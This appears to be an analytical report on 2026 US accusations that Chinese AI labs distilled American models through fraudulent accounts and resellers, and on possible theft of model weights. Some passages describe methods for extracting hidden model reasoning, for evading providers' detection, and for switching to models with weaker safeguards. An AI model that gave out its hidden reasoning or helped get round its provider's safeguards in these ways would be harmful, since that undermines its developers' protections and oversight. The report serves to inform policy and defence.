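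Attackers can do some of this without stealing a model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. A stolen model therefore adds danger only if it can do more than GLM-5.3. After the jumps in capability in April, it could do a lot more, but nobody has measured the difference for a real attacker with a stolen copy.

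A similar argument applies to biological weapons, though it is weaker when the thief is a state. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. A thief could remove those safeguards, and instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date when a new model appears. But the tests were about novices, and a government with its own laboratories and trained biologists has less to gain. The greater risk may be that the government loses control of the stolen copy and someone less skilled gets it.

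A stolen model could also help the thief build the next one by writing code, running experiments and producing training data. Bengio and colleagues mention AI speeding up AI research as one way that progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030. If progress does accelerate this way, a three-month lead will be worth more than it is now. As Mowshowitz puts it, "the months are denser now". But the stolen model would also become obsolete sooner, so the thief would have to use it to build better models almost immediately. That again takes chips, which a Chinese lab would have to divert from its own training runs or its customers.

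## The view that the evidence shows less than is claimed

The claim that China has a national plan and the fear of stolen model weights both rely heavily on motive. Sceptics answer that a motive doesn't prove a theft, and that American officials have released less evidence to the public than their language suggests.

No single critic makes all the sceptical arguments. Chinese officials reject the accusations outright. Some AI researchers, such as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, object mainly to how the US government describes distillation. Others doubt that distillation matters much to Chinese AI progress.

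### Beijing's answer

The Chinese embassy in Washington has replied to each round of accusations. In April, after Kratsios's memo, spokesperson Liu Pengyu opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." and said China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). In June, in response to CrowdStrike's report on hacking, the embassy said China opposes hacking and fights it under the law, and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says*. In September, after the advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI, spokesperson Liu Chang accused the US of "hyping" distillation to attack China's AI industry and urged it to "respect facts,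 discard bias", according to TASS's *Diplomat rejects US allegations of Chinese companies copying US AI technology*.

China's Commerce Ministry gave the fullest argument the same day. It said that distillation is a neutral technique companies everywhere use, and that American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry called the accusations groundless and a double standard, threatened countermeasures if Washington acts on them, and offered talks, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

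*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the American agencies provided no evidence. It also quotes Liu Wei, a Beijing laboratory director, who objects that Washington is forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese government and military. Liu has a point, since the agencies said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

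But the officials say distillation is normal without addressing the specific complaint that Chinese labs got access through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Payment records or messages tying the accounts to the labs would count heavily against Beijing's denial.

### What the accused companies say

The companies have said very little. Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June, did not immediately respond to Reuters, though it is contesting its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment on the September advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Their silence doesn't prove much, because a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to keep quiet whether or not it is guilty.

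Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied in July after Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Xian pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

This is a good argument against the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the idea that Fable helped. Fable first went on sale on 9 June, before US restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw it, so Moonshot had a few more days than Xian allowed for. A lab can also add another model's answers late in training, or use that model to grade its own model's attempts. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic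 accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Moonshot could largely settle this by letting an outside expert test versions of K3 saved before and after Fable became available. Kratsios's accusation would look weak if an early June version was already about as good as the finished model, and stronger if K3 improved suddenly in July.

### Is it theft?

*The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarises Lambert's objection to the phrase "distillation attacks", which is that it lumps together a standard technique that every lab uses and the abuse of an API through jailbreaks, false identities and broken terms of service. Lambert worries that this confusion is now shaping bills in Congress that could also harm American companies.

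Even the accusers accept that distillation can be legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese labs, also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July over covert distillation that "cross[es] the line into IP theft". His wording implies that some distillation doesn't cross that line.

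The Commerce Ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models. The American lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But this is a poor example of a double standard, because Thinking Machines had a lawful way to use an open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models.

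The charge of hypocrisy is stronger on training data. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and are seeking more than $3 billion in one of the claims. Anthropic says this was fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reasonably replies that copyright owners can take American AI companies to American courts, whereas US prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China. It also argues that the US government has a security interest in keeping these capabilities away from China's military, regardless of how American labs got their data. That may justify a government response, but it doesn't make a model's answers stolen property.

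US law doesn't yet settle whether they are. Shen reported that in July several AI experts pointed out that copyright doesn't cover a model's output. Just Security concedes that it is a "novel question" whether systematically extracted answers count as trade secrets, and suggests that computer-fraud law may fit better because the labs allegedly used fraudulent credentials. Economic espionage would be even harder to prove, because prosecutors would need to show a trade secret and then meet the same test of intent or knowledge as in the Linwei Ding case. The jury convicted Ding of economic espionage, but the judge overturned those convictions, and the Justice Department has appealed.

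The sceptics are right that nobody has shown distillation to be espionage. But if the labs did open thousands of accounts under false names to get around a ban, "breach of contract" is too mild a description.

The sceptics' case is also weaker for hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers. Providers sell ordinary answers to anyone who pays, but many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, partly to stop rivals from training on it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how distillers trick models into revealing it. Developers can more plausibly call this reasoning a secret because they have tried to hide it. A court ruling that it is a trade secret would seriously weaken the sceptics' case, as would proof that a lab used accounts stolen from real customers.

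### Who benefits from the accusations

Anthropic sent its letter about Alibaba to two senators just before a hearing on AI, asking Congress to help American labs share information about threats, close loopholes that give Chinese labs access to advanced chips, and penalise labs that distil. Anthropic would benefit from these measures even if its accusations were exaggerated, since many companies prefer cheaper Chinese models to its own. According to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calls this a "kick away the ladder" tactic.

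Security firms also profit from alarm. CrowdStrike gave its June announcement the headline "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", and attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to China-linked groups. But CrowdStrike counts chipmakers, IT consultants and ordinary software firms as technology companies and, as AsiaOne noted, didn't identify the companies targeted. The 58% figure therefore doesn't measure how often anyone tries to steal an AI model.

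The US government is competing with China, but it doesn't simply do what the AI companies want. In June the Commerce Department held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, and in the same month it restricted Anthropic's best models. Many sceptics have interests too. Tian comes from China's AI industry and was talking to a state newspaper. Lambert's institute uses distillation to build open-weight models. The dozens of start-ups that wrote to the administration in July opposing strict curbs on foreign models presumably value those models' low prices.

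Knowing who benefits from a claim is a reason to check it rather than reject it, but outsiders can check only small parts of the main claims.

| Claim | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot staff were behind some accounts (Anthropic) | Staff members' public profiles | The request data that Anthropic matched to the profiles |
| MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day (Anthropic) | The date Anthropic released the model | MiniMax's traffic |
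| Chinese labs trained on the answers (Anthropic, OpenAI) | The finished open-weight models | The training data |
| Chinese officials were probably aware (NSA, CISA and FBI) | The agencies' stated judgement | Any classified intelligence behind it |
| China-linked groups lead state intrusions into technology firms (CrowdStrike) | The totals | The victims' names and the case files |

Even the totals depend on judgement. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan compares finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", WYSU reports. In one case, the operators of a network of fraudulent accounts deliberately mixed distillation with unrelated requests. A count of all requests from such accounts could include a lot of ordinary use, and it would miss undetected campaigns.

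The best reply to the argument from interest is that several companies have made similar accusations. Anthropic named Moonshot in February, and OpenAI did so in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI has its own logs, so its accusation counts against the sceptics. But it counts for less because OpenAI also has a commercial interest and had already agreed with Anthropic and Google to share information about distillation. Similar accusations may now partly reflect the same leads.

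The US government has published evidence about hacking that is easier to check. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes the Justice Department's seizure in August of internet domains from a group of Chinese hacking contractors. A public filing named the company they worked for and listed China's Ministry of State Security and army among its clients. This is still one side's account, but other investigators can look into the company and its domains.

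AI companies could make their claims easier to test. They could let an independent auditor inspect the logs, or sue and face questions about their evidence in court. They could also plant unusual but harmless patterns in answers to suspicious accounts. Anyone could then check whether a Chinese open-weight model later reproduced those patterns much more often than expected by chance. Investigators would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as people having posted the answers online.

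### How much Chinese labs did themselves

Some sceptics accept that the labs distilled American models but say it explains little of their success. China's Foreign Ministry credits "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). Beren (2026) argues more carefully, in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, that answers from the best models are an excellent way to start a new model on reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing them would not greatly hamper the labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly expects a temporary setback for some labs, mostly independent ones, whereas large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

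Published research supports this view. In 2024 DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs while answering, and group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. DeepSeek could hardly have learned the attention design by querying a closed American model, because a model's answers don't show how its internal parts are arranged.

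Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that OpenAI and Google, with far more computing power, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. That is a good reason to doubt that Chinese labs will out-invent American ones. It doesn't show that Chinese labs need distillation to follow a few months behind, since they also learn from published papers.

CNAS argues that if distillation weren't helping the labs, going to so much trouble over it would be "a remarkable strategic error". It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is fairly good evidence that distillation is useful, but it doesn't show how useful, because a shortcut can be worth taking even if it saves only a few weeks.

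CNAS's numbers are less convincing. It cites Lambert's estimate that the answers Anthropic reported in February came to 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It says that even a third of this would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 model, about 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". A third is about 8 to 21 times as much, and DeepSeek got far less than a third. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, which at the average length comes to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. The comparison works much better for MiniMax, which had most of the exchanges.

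CNAS concedes that nobody can yet separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese labs' own work. Chinese models do relatively well on science and coding tests and worse on abstract puzzles. The labs could have produced this pattern by copying the skills that are easiest to extract, or by spending limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for. A direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

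Independent progress is also getting harder to define. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, notes that the best open-weight models are now good enough to act as teachers, so a lab can distil without using Claude or GPT. CNAS draws the opposite lesson, that once one Chinese lab has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely learn from the result. A lab that never opened a false account might therefore still owe some of its progress to Claude.

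Beren's claim would be wrong if American providers shut distillers out for a year and Chinese labs fell much further behind with no change in their supply of chips. Nobody has been able to test this so far, because new accounts have typically replaced banned ones within hours.

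## Distillation through paid access, and whether the Chinese state is behind it

Most accusations against Chinese labs concern answers they obtained, one request at a time, from services that American companies sell to the public. Turning those answers into a better model takes several steps.

### From a rival's answers to a trained model

In distillation, a lab trains one model, called the student, on answers from another, called the teacher. The lab picks a skill, such as fixing bugs in large programs, and prepares thousands of varied tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers. Some will be wrong or badly written, so the lab filters them. It can test code by running it, and it might have another model score prose. Then it trains the student on the remaining tasks and answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the student's weights so that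 it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's answer to the same task or a similar one.

Some distillation is done openly. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They published the method and warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

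Besides answering questions, a teacher model can clean training data and grade the student model's work, and CNAS describes labs using American models for both. In grading, the student attempts a problem, the teacher marks the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the approaches that earned good marks more likely. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it could in principle become better than the teacher at that skill.

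### Why labs want the reasoning

Current models work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, from which a student model can learn very little about solving the next one. The student can learn from every step of the working, which shows what approach the teacher model tried, where it found a mistake and how it checked the result.

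Many American developers hide their models' reasoning, so labs distilling those models put a lot of effort into recovering it. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This produces a plausible explanation that may not match the model's actual reasoning. Later methods got closer to it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. DeepSeek and Moonshot abused a feature that lets Claude refer back to its earlier reasoning, and got it to write out the hidden text.

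Even a good set of answers doesn't contain the original model's weights, architecture or training methods, and it teaches the student model mainly about the kinds of task the lab asked about. The lab also needs a capable base model to start from. Anthropic says the original model's safeguards don't carry over either. It adds that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the collected answers barely touch those subjects, because better reasoning helps with everything, but it gives no figures for that finding.

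### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI has been drawing attention to distillation since early 2025, around the time DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a February 2026 memo that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* says OpenAI also accused DeepSeek in the memo of using disguised methods.

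That month Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it spotted the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. In September it reported another campaign, with over 100 million prompts. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* says the operators spread their requests across thousands of compromised credentials and fraudulent accounts. Google says its countermeasures made the answers less useful.

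Google did not name anyone in either case. People often cite its figures alongside accusations against China, but the figures don't show that a Chinese lab was responsible.

In a February post, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. In September it gave counts for five labs and described two more, MiniMax and SenseTime, without counts.

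| Disclosed in 2026 | Lab accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | April to June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
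| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These counts don't show a clear trend. Alibaba's total grew fivefold between two disclosures whose periods overlap. Its campaign may have sped up, since it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, but Anthropic may also have got better at recognising Alibaba's accounts. DeepSeek's traffic for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

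Not every exchange produced an answer that a lab trained on. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already extracted. Anthropic also found that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools.

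Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. It based those it made in February on IP addresses, account metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same operators. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product plans. This kind of evidence can link accounts to a company more readily than it can show a government ministry's involvement.

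### How transfer stations serve distillation

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a lab there needs someone else's access, which it can get from a transfer station. Transfer station operators hold large pools of accounts with American providers and pass customers' requests through them, usually using servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. The provider may therefore see an account in Singapore when the customer is in Hangzhou.

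CNAS reports that developers, researchers and others also use these services for ordinary work, and that the leading reseller of Claude access has completed over 50,000 transactions. Ordinary customers fund the network, and their requests for translation and debugging hide the prompts that labs send for distillation. Operators expect to lose accounts, and one large service, CloseAI, lists bans as an operating cost.

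Anthropic says operators get some of this paid access by opening accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or by using API keys stolen from real companies. A lab that pays a transfer station may therefore be using a stolen key without knowing it, so proving that the lab distilled Claude wouldn't by itself prove that it stole credentials.

Some transfer stations also save the exchanges that pass through them and sell the transcripts. SenseTime's training data included exchanges bought from outside vendors, and a lab that buys answers this way doesn't need its own accounts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the service is meant to collect exchanges. That's plausible, but reselling popular models can also be profitable.

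Prompts are the hardest thing for a distiller to disguise from a provider, because a transfer station can hide who sent them but the model still has to process their text. A single request for a careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it across hundreds of accounts do not. Distillers respond by splitting their requests between the developer's own API and cloud companies such as AWS, so that no single company sees the whole pattern.

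### What the September advisory alleges

In their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies did so "likely with Chinese government awareness", and use similar wording about the Chinese AI sector's overall distillation strategy.

| Company | When, and for which model | American models listed |
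|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025, for V3 and R1 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" and GPT-5; Grok 4 |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025, for Kimi K2 and K3 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1 and Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image; Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 |
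| Alibaba | Late 2025, for its Qwen models | Claude 4, Claude Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025, for M2 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026, for Step 4 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 (standard and Codex) and GPT-5 (Mini and Pro); Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

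The agencies say that the companies reach these models through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies and aggregators, which connect customers to many models and can hide who is asking. The companies use transfer stations to get round geographic restrictions, and buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams to save money. When a provider blocks one path, their software switches to another. The agencies recommend altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, but this defence is less certain because the companies test the answers they receive for signs of tampering.

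The companies sought largely commercial skills, including legal work and creative writing for DeepSeek and customer service for Alibaba. MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to make the tool identify as a MiniMax product.

Anthropic's September report supports the advisory on five of the six companies. It omits StepFun and lists Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the advisory does not name. But the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's records.

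### Do the dates fit?

A model can't learn from answers that don't exist yet, so release dates offer a simple check that anyone can make.

| Chinese model | First released | American model that allegedly helped | Released | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
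| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Barely |

DeepSeek's entry has the most problems. Of the 12 American models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1 came out on 20 January 2025. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the advisory's own period of late 2024 to mid-2025.

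Some of the mismatch may come from loose naming. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for later models, and V3.2, released in December 2025, was late enough to have been distilled from every model on the list. MiniMax likewise released M2.1 in December, after Gemini 3 Pro. Loose naming doesn't explain the mismatch for R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May 2025, before the release of Grok 4 and the three models from August and September.

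The list also doesn't include an obvious source for the reasoning that the advisory accuses DeepSeek of extracting for R1. R1 attracted attention because it worked through problems at length before answering. GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't do that, and OpenAI's o1, which does, isn't on the list.

Other entries suggest that the agencies were careless about names. "GPT-4 Nano" was never a product, though GPT-4.1 nano was. Nano Banana is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so Moonshot's list counts one model twice. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so there is little wrong with using its answers.

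The list can't be an accurate account of which American models trained which Chinese ones, and the agencies should correct it. But the campaigns may still have happened. Analysts who copied names from Chinese companies' internal files or request logs might well end up with a list like this, and those files and logs would be good evidence.

The agencies' most striking claim about Moonshot is that the company extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. The dates are consistent with this, but the report from Anthropic, which runs Fable, gives it little support for now. Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the lab it describes targeting Fable is Zhipu. It says the vast majority of the requests forwarded in Moonshot's case went to Opus. Moonshot could have reached Fable through a cloud company or bought transcripts, and Anthropic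 might not have seen either. The US government may also know something that Anthropic doesn't.

### Is distillation the "core" of these firms' work?

The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement", and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the models' answers badly, but one would need to know how much worse the Chinese models would be without those answers to call distillation the core.

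The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure does leave out much of the cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek's technical report said that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning by training the same open-weight, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model each way. After large-scale reinforcement learning with no teacher model, it scored 47% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. Distillation therefore closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the reinforcement-learning version and R1.

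DeepSeek's result is close to a best case for distillation, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could see all of its reasoning, the student was much smaller, and the test covered one narrow skill. A lab has less to gain if its model is already close to Claude in ability and it sees only part of Claude's reasoning. Still, several labs in Anthropic's reports collected far more than 800,000 exchanges. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it hasn't said how large the gains were. CNAS cites Epoch AI measurements that also showed meaningful improvements on particular tests.

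Distillation can greatly improve a model at a chosen skill, but no one has published a measurement of how much of the gap between leading Chinese and American models it has closed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. The Straits Times reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

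Lianhe Zaobao's *美媒：中国企业转向蒸馏Gemini模型 谷歌将加强防堵*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic said in October it had cut the data distillers obtain by about 90% to 99%, and that OpenAI has also tightened its defences. These restrictions may provide a better test of whether distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' work. If it is, their next models should be noticeably weaker. The article says that some release plans have already slipped.

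The result is hard to interpret because Washington tightened chip controls in November and Chinese companies appear to have switched to distilling Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon models. Google is now banning suspicious accounts. The switch shows that the companies still value distillation enough to look for another source.

### What "awareness" shows

US intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" to mean a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. If the agencies followed that convention, their assessment implies a roughly 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government didn't know.

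That is odd if awareness only means having heard the accusation. OpenAI has complained since early 2025, and Anthropic named three labs in February. The Straits Times reports that US officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. The agencies presumably mean something stronger, such as officials learning of the campaigns from the companies themselves, perhaps while they were under way. The word "awareness" doesn't specify which officials knew, when they found out or what they did about it.

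Beijing encourages distillation in general. In January eight government agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that supports it, mainly as a way to make models small and cheap enough for factories. But Reuters found that Chinese government documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions also told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which they would have less need to ask if they were carrying out a government assignment.

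The forwarded requests are even harder to reconcile with close state control. Anthropic says that one user whose request Moonshot passed to Claude was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. This user had uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities. Another Moonshot user, an engineer, exposed working credentials from several large Chinese companies. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a system for a Chinese police bureau. A government supervising these campaigns would hardly have wanted an American company to receive such material. The Chinese business news outlet Caixin put the leak of Chinese users' data in the headline of its report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

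Officials may have asked for better models and never learned how the labs were getting them. That would be loose encouragement, and it would undercut the claim that the government knew about the campaigns.

CNAS sees the similar methods of the three labs that Anthropic named in February as a possible sign of coordination. Shared suppliers explain the similarity at least as well, because rivals that rent the same accounts will appear to use similar methods. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

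CNAS reports that some large transfer stations send requests over networks run by the state-linked carriers China Telecom and China Unicom. Chinese security services could therefore learn who is using American models, and for what. Ordinary Chinese internet traffic also crosses those networks, so the route alone does not show who ordered the requests. Alibaba's disputed place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies likewise concerns the company's ties, not this campaign.

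### What would establish state direction

The best evidence of state direction would be a document or intercepted message in which an official told a lab which American model to distil or which skills to extract. A contract that paid for the collected answers would be nearly as good. A general subsidy for AI would be much weaker evidence, because companies that never used Claude can receive one too.

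Investigators could also look at whether the labs divide the work. A central planner would probably avoid paying several companies to extract the same thing, and might assign coding to one and mathematics to another, then pool the results. The activity Anthropic and the agencies describe looks more like competition, with several labs separately targeting reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Finding DeepSeek's collected answers in Alibaba's training data would suggest coordination, unless either company had bought them from a reseller.

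A state would have an obvious use for the result of Zhipu's campaign. Anthropic says that before the company released GLM-5.3, it built hacking exercises from public records of software flaws and used American models to solve them and grade the solutions. It gave up on Fable because of the safeguards and moved to models that its staff thought had weaker ones. But a company that wants to sell security tools might do the same. Evidence that a security agency had requested the exercises, or had received the answers before the model's release, would make the commercial explanation much less likely.

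## What China-linked intrusions have taken from AI developers and users

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that a China-linked hacking group has obtained Claude's weights or a model that a hospital has fine-tuned on its own records. Taking either requires a break-in or an insider, whereas a lab that distils Claude gets only its answers. Investigators have documented a long espionage campaign by a group that was looking for AI research, several attempts to phish people who work on AI, and many break-ins at technology companies.

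The hackers got much further in some of these cases than in others. "Interest" here means a group searched for AI material or chose targets likely to have it. "Attempt" means it tried to get into an account or network, "access" means it succeeded, and "loss" means a named source says AI material left the victim's systems. Access is easy to mistake for loss because a group that controls a network could usually have copied a model stored there, whether or not it did.

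### Has anyone stolen weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. This statement doesn't cover thefts that victims kept secret or never noticed. It also doesn't cover the Meta and Mistral models that RAND counts as irreversible leaks, if those are considered leaks rather than thefts.

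The same report explains why theft by a state in particular might go unnoticed. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, and others have made no public commitment. Research also suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

The December 2025 statement is now out of date because of extortionists, not China. In the second quarter of 2026, they stole AI models from companies and threatened to publish them, according to Google's September report. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the victims were in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, and media and entertainment, in North America and Europe. ITmedia reports that the healthcare organisation that lost its own models also lost AI research data, and that a company that generates media with AI lost source code, prompts and scripts for its models.

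A stolen "model" presumably includes its weights, since it would be little use without them. But nobody has said publicly how large these models were, whether the victims had trained them from scratch or fine-tuned someone else's, or whether the thieves could run them. Google treats the thefts as extortion and links none of them to a government. A ransom demand gives no reason to suspect a Chinese group, but it doesn't rule one out, since some Chinese state hackers, such as APT41, also steal for profit.

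On 4 December the Financial Times, citing security reviews, reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to Chinese and other state-backed hackers, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. The Israeli outlet ynet ran a headline warning that Chinese hackers could steal the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude (*חשש בארה"ב*, 2026). These judgements concern how well the companies could resist a theft and don't show whether one has happened.

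### UNC6508 and the research hospitals

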